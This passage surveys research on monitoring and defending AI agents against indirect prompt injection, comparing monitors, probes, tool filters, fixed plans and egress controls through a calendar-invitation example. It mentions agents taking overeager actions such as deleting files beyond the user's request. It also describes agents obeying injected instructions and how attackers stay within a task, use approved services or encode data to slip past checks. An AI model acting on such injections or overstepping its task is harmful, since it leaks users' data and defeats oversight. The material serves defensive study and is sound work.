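Zheng and colleagues also ran the monitor on 100 recorded sessions from an Nvidia dataset, which they had labelled by hand. StepGuard flagged 44 of the 50 sessions in which the agent had done something unsafe, and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 50. Half of those 50 contained an attack that the agent hadn't carried out, so they were harder to judge than everyday work, but a false-alarm rate of 24% would still be a burden. The paper lists adaptive attackers among the things its tests don't cover.

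Anthropic already checks an agent's actions in Claude Code. The product's auto mode lets the agent continue without asking the user to approve each step, and it stops about 83% of overeager actions. These are actions that go beyond what the user asked for in order to finish the task, such as deleting files that were in the way.

The 83% figure shows that a check on actions can miss about one in six of the cases it was built for, even when no attacker is trying to cause the actions or evade the check. It therefore doesn't measure protection against injection. An injected action might be easier to catch, since it often has nothing to do with the user's task, or harder, if the attacker has worded the injection so that the action looks like part of the task.

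### The 76.7% figure for frontier models

A monitor can also judge a session after it has finished, when all the evidence is available. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites a result that even frontier general-purpose models reach only 76.7% F1 when they judge the full record of a session.

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are bad) with recall (another name for the true-positive rate). If P is precision and R is recall, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

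In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models whether each of 1,000 synthetic sessions was safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, with a precision of 68.5% and a recall of 87.1%. The benchmark has 497 unsafe sessions and 503 safe ones, so these rates imply that GPT-5.4 caught about 433 unsafe sessions and wrongly flagged about 199 safe ones, a false-positive rate of roughly 40%. A judge that flagged all 1,000 sessions would have had an F1 of 66.4%, only about ten points lower than GPT-5.4's.

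This weak result doesn't measure how well frontier models detect injections, because ATBench covers eight categories of risk, including mistakes the agent makes without an attacker's influence, and GPT-5.4 has since had several successors. The result also depends heavily on the test. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same model on ATBench themselves, its F1 was 69.8%, but it scored above 90% on two other collections of whole sessions. On a benchmark that focuses on injection and tests whether models can judge single actions, it scored 90.3% and StepGuard scored 93.0%.

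### How AgentDrift labels a hijacked step

A verdict on a whole session tells a company that something went wrong, but not which document to distrust or which actions to undo. A monitor that could point to the right steps would need training data with labels on each step. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, offer 12,536 synthetic sessions in which all 71,024 steps have one of four labels:

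| Label | Meaning | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The step serves the user's task | The agent reads the day's email or books the meeting |
| Injection point | A tool returns a hostile instruction that the agent goes on to obey | The agent lists the week's calendar entries |
| Hijacked | The action serves the attacker | The agent forwards the user's mail |
| Failed injection | A tool returns a hostile instruction that the agent refuses | The agent lists the entries and declines to do what the stranger's one demands |

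A session counts as compromised only if it contains a hijacked step. In 5,536 sessions the agent obeys an injection, and in 1,500 it resists one. Another 1,500 sessions are harmless but look suspicious. In one of these, a colleague's email asks for a document to be sent to the company's own audit address. A detector that reacts to hostile or alarming wording should do badly on these last two groups.

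In some compromised sessions, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In others, the agent obeys for a step or two and then recovers, or it continues the user's task and takes a single hijacked step later. In the DriftNet test, a simple classifier that counted suspicious words, outside addresses and similar features caught 90.2% of the complete hijacks, but only 11.1% of the sessions in which the agent recovered and 17.1% of those in which the hijacked step was delayed.

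### DriftNet

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet, a small model with fewer than two million parameters, on this dataset. Its input for each step includes the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments of the call, the tool's output and the results of simple factual checks, such as whether the call contains an email address from outside the user's organisation and contacts. Because DriftNet processes all the steps together, it can connect a strange action with something the agent read three steps earlier.

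On 1,722 sessions it hadn't trained on, DriftNet flagged 763 of the 775 compromised ones, a true-positive rate of 98.5%. It wrongly flagged 8 of 525 ordinary sessions, 6 of 204 suspicious-looking ones and none of the 218 in which the agent had resisted an injection. In 98.7% of the compromised sessions, it identified exactly where the injection came in. Its F1 was 98.3%, which isn't directly comparable with the 76.7% on ATBench, because DriftNet trained on sessions from the same source as its test and only had to detect injections.

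Giving one verdict per session keeps false alarms from accumulating with every tool output. DriftNet flagged 1.5% of ordinary sessions, which averaged fewer than six steps. A detector that checked each output separately would need a false-positive rate of about 0.3% per output to match that. Even at DriftNet's rate, only about 6% of its alarms would be real if one session in 1,000 were compromised.

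These results may not carry over to real agents. A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the sessions. Each session has an invented user with a name, an employer and contacts, and many of these users appear mostly in one kind of session. A program that only looked up the user would classify 86.9% of sessions correctly, compared with 55.0% for always giving the more common answer. DriftNet might have learned some of these associations, although they can't explain how it finds the right step within a session. PIGuard's results showed that a high score on texts that resemble the training data can disappear on other texts.

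An attacker might adapt by keeping the hijacked actions inside the user's own systems, as happened in 11 of the 12 misses. Those actions, such as freezing a bank card or moving an email to another folder, involved no outside address that could reveal the attack. In 9 of the 12 misses, the supposedly hostile tool output contained no readable instruction, so faulty data probably explains part of the failure. Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. DriftNet works from a log, so it doesn't block the user's tasks or add waiting time, but the version they tested can't stop an email before the agent sends it.

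### When the model recognises the attack and obeys anyway

The monitors above judge an agent from outside, but Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside the agent's model. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, they trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict whether the latest tool output contained an injection. The probe uses the numbers the model has computed once it has processed that output but before it begins its response.

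The probe worked well on all eight open models tested. Its AUC (the measure Fomin used, on which 1 is perfect) was between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were all absent from its training. AUC doesn't measure how many injections the probe would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%, so these results can't be compared with Liu's for separate detectors.

So the models had detected that something was wrong, but many of them still carried out the attack. To find out why, Dong and colleagues examined the written reasoning at 634 points where the probe had correctly raised an alarm. Commonly, the reasoning either never mentioned the risk, or recognised it but the model still followed the attacker's instructions as if they were the user's. *BrowseSafe++* also found that models obeyed injections that they could identify in a separate test.

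When the model's reasoning contained an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. Dong and colleagues therefore built a defence that adds such reasoning. If the probe's score exceeds 0.5, software inserts a short warning about injection at the start of the model's reasoning, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. They compared this with adding a plain safety reminder to the end of every tool output, which needs no detection. The table shows results for four of the six models they tested, under the attack conditions they had found hardest.

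| Agent's model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: reminder | Attack success: probe | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: reminder | Tasks completed: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 68.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.3% | 66.8% |

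The probe helped most on the weaker models. On Qwen3.5-27B, the plain reminder did almost as well, which is another sign that AgentDojo's standard attacks are crude. With the probe, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by up to 5.6 percentage points on three of the four models. The probe should add little delay because it uses numbers the model already computes. Despite the warning, 7% of attacks on GPT-oss-20B succeeded.

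The probe has been tested against a limited kind of adaptive attack, in which a program rewrote injections until they hijacked the agent but didn't optimise them to evade the probe. The probe still separated these injections from harmless outputs almost perfectly on the two models tested. Dong and colleagues state that their tests don't establish robustness against someone who optimises directly against the probe or the inserted warning.

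Developers who rent a closed model can't read its activations, but they may be able to run a probe on a small open model instead. A probe on Qwen3-8B performed about as well on sessions from other models as those models' own probes did. Developers would have to run the small model on the whole conversation at every turn.

### Limiting the tools and fixing the plan

Unlike all of these checks, the tool filter in the Task Shield comparison doesn't depend on anything recognising the attack. It gives the agent only the tools that the user's task requires. An agent that has to summarise email and book a meeting doesn't need a tool for sending mail, so it can't forward any messages, however persuasive the stranger's entry is. On GPT-4o, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 6.8%.

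The tool filter can't stop an attack that uses the same tool as the task. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, where fraudulent and legitimate payments can use the same tool, 11.1% of attacks still succeeded. The filter also has to predict which tools the task will need, and the agent fails if a necessary one is missing. When there were no attacks, the agent completed about as many tasks with the filter as without any defence. Under attack, it completed 56.3% with the filter, compared with 69.8% with Task Shield.

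CaMeL, a 2025 design by a team that includes some of AgentDojo's creators, also fixes the order of the steps. An ordinary agent chooses its next step after every tool output, but CaMeL takes the whole plan from the user's request. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, the request determines which steps the program runs and how data passes between them, and untrusted data can never change the program's flow. Dong and colleagues add that CaMeL tracks where data came from and gives different parts of the system separate permissions.

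For the calendar task, such a plan might read:

1. Fetch today's emails and summarise them for the user.
2. Fetch this week's calendar and find a free half-hour.
3. Book that half-hour with Maria.

The stranger's entry arrives in step 2, as data for finding a free slot. The sentence about forwarding mail may still mislead a model that reads the entry, but the plan has no step that forwards anything, and that model can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on the sentence's wording, so rewriting it 800 times wouldn't help the stranger. To succeed, the stranger would need a fault in the software or a task in which the plan itself sends data somewhere harmful.

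Planning every action in advance makes an agent less flexible. Nobody can write a full plan for a context-dependent task, such as "deal with the requests in my accountant's email", before reading the email. The system must either let the email's contents determine the agent's next steps, which removes the protection for that task, or require the user to read the email and spell out the steps. Benchmarks can fail to measure this loss of flexibility. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, the work on AgentDyn showed that a defence can do well on older benchmarks by ignoring every third-party instruction, although most such instructions in practice are harmless and helpful.

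### Controlling where data can go

An egress control is a rule outside the model that limits where an agent can send data. In the simplest version, a program between the agent and the network blocks any request to an address that isn't on an approved list. This check takes very little time, and the wording of an injection doesn't affect it because the program doesn't read the injection.

Such a list suits some agents better than others. A coding agent may need only the company's code store and a few software libraries. A research agent has to open whatever pages a search turns up, so a short list would stop most of its work. With a long list or none, the agent can send out stolen text by putting it in the web address it requests.

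Attackers have adapted to egress controls in real products, although the known ones were researchers. EchoLeak and the Claude Cowork upload both sent data out through an approved address, and the Cowork upload used a stranger's account. Rules therefore have to cover the account as well as the address, and someone has to work out what each approved service could do with the data. Enforcement can also fail, as one of the ReLeak attacks showed.

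OpenAI's Safe Url checks the data as well as the destination. If a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, Safe Url either asks the user first or blocks the transfer. The agent can open an unfamiliar page without interruption as long as the request carries nothing from the conversation. Like a list of addresses, this works even if neither the model nor a separate filter has detected an injection.

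Blocking a legitimate transfer, such as entering a delivery address on a shop's website, prevents the user's task from being completed. Asking the user to approve the transfer takes their attention and protects them only if they read the request carefully. Someone who has approved forty delivery addresses may well approve the next request without noticing that it contains a passage from a private email. An attacker could also try to disguise the data, for example by having the agent paraphrase or encode it, which would make it harder to match with the conversation. OpenAI's March 2026 article explains the mechanism but doesn't report how well it works against such attempts.

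### The calendar invitation again

Suppose the stranger's entry tells the agent to forward today's mail to an outside address. Task Shield would probably score that instruction at 0 against both of the user's requests, attach a warning to the calendar output, and block the call if the agent tried to make it anyway. StepGuard would evaluate the call using both the stranger's entry and the user's request, and would have a good chance of stopping it. DriftNet would probably identify both the entry and the forwarded mail in the log, but only after the mail had been sent.

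With a tool filter, the agent couldn't forward mail, and with CaMeL, the plan would have no step for it. A list of approved network addresses might not help, because the agent forwards mail through the company's own mail service, which has to be on the list. The company would therefore need a rule about recipients. If the entry instead told the agent to open a web address containing the mail, either the list or Safe Url could stop it.

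A cleverer stranger would stay within the task. The stranger could write in the calendar entry that anyone who books a meeting this week must paste the day's correspondence into the invitation and copy in the office coordinator, giving the stranger's own address as the coordinator's. The agent would then leak the mail through the call that the user asked for. Task Shield would likely give that call a positive score, the tool filter has to permit it, and the invitation would leave through an approved service. A monitor that compares recipients with the user's contacts might notice the extra address. The Minimizer, the firewall that trims what an agent sends to a tool, might delete the correspondence. CaMeL's plan would invite only Maria, if the software took her address from the user's contacts and not from the calendar.

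Even then, the stranger could affect the result without giving the agent any instruction. They could add enough fake appointments to leave only one free half-hour in the week, and the agent would correctly book Maria into it. The summary will also pass on to the user any claims in the day's emails, true or false.
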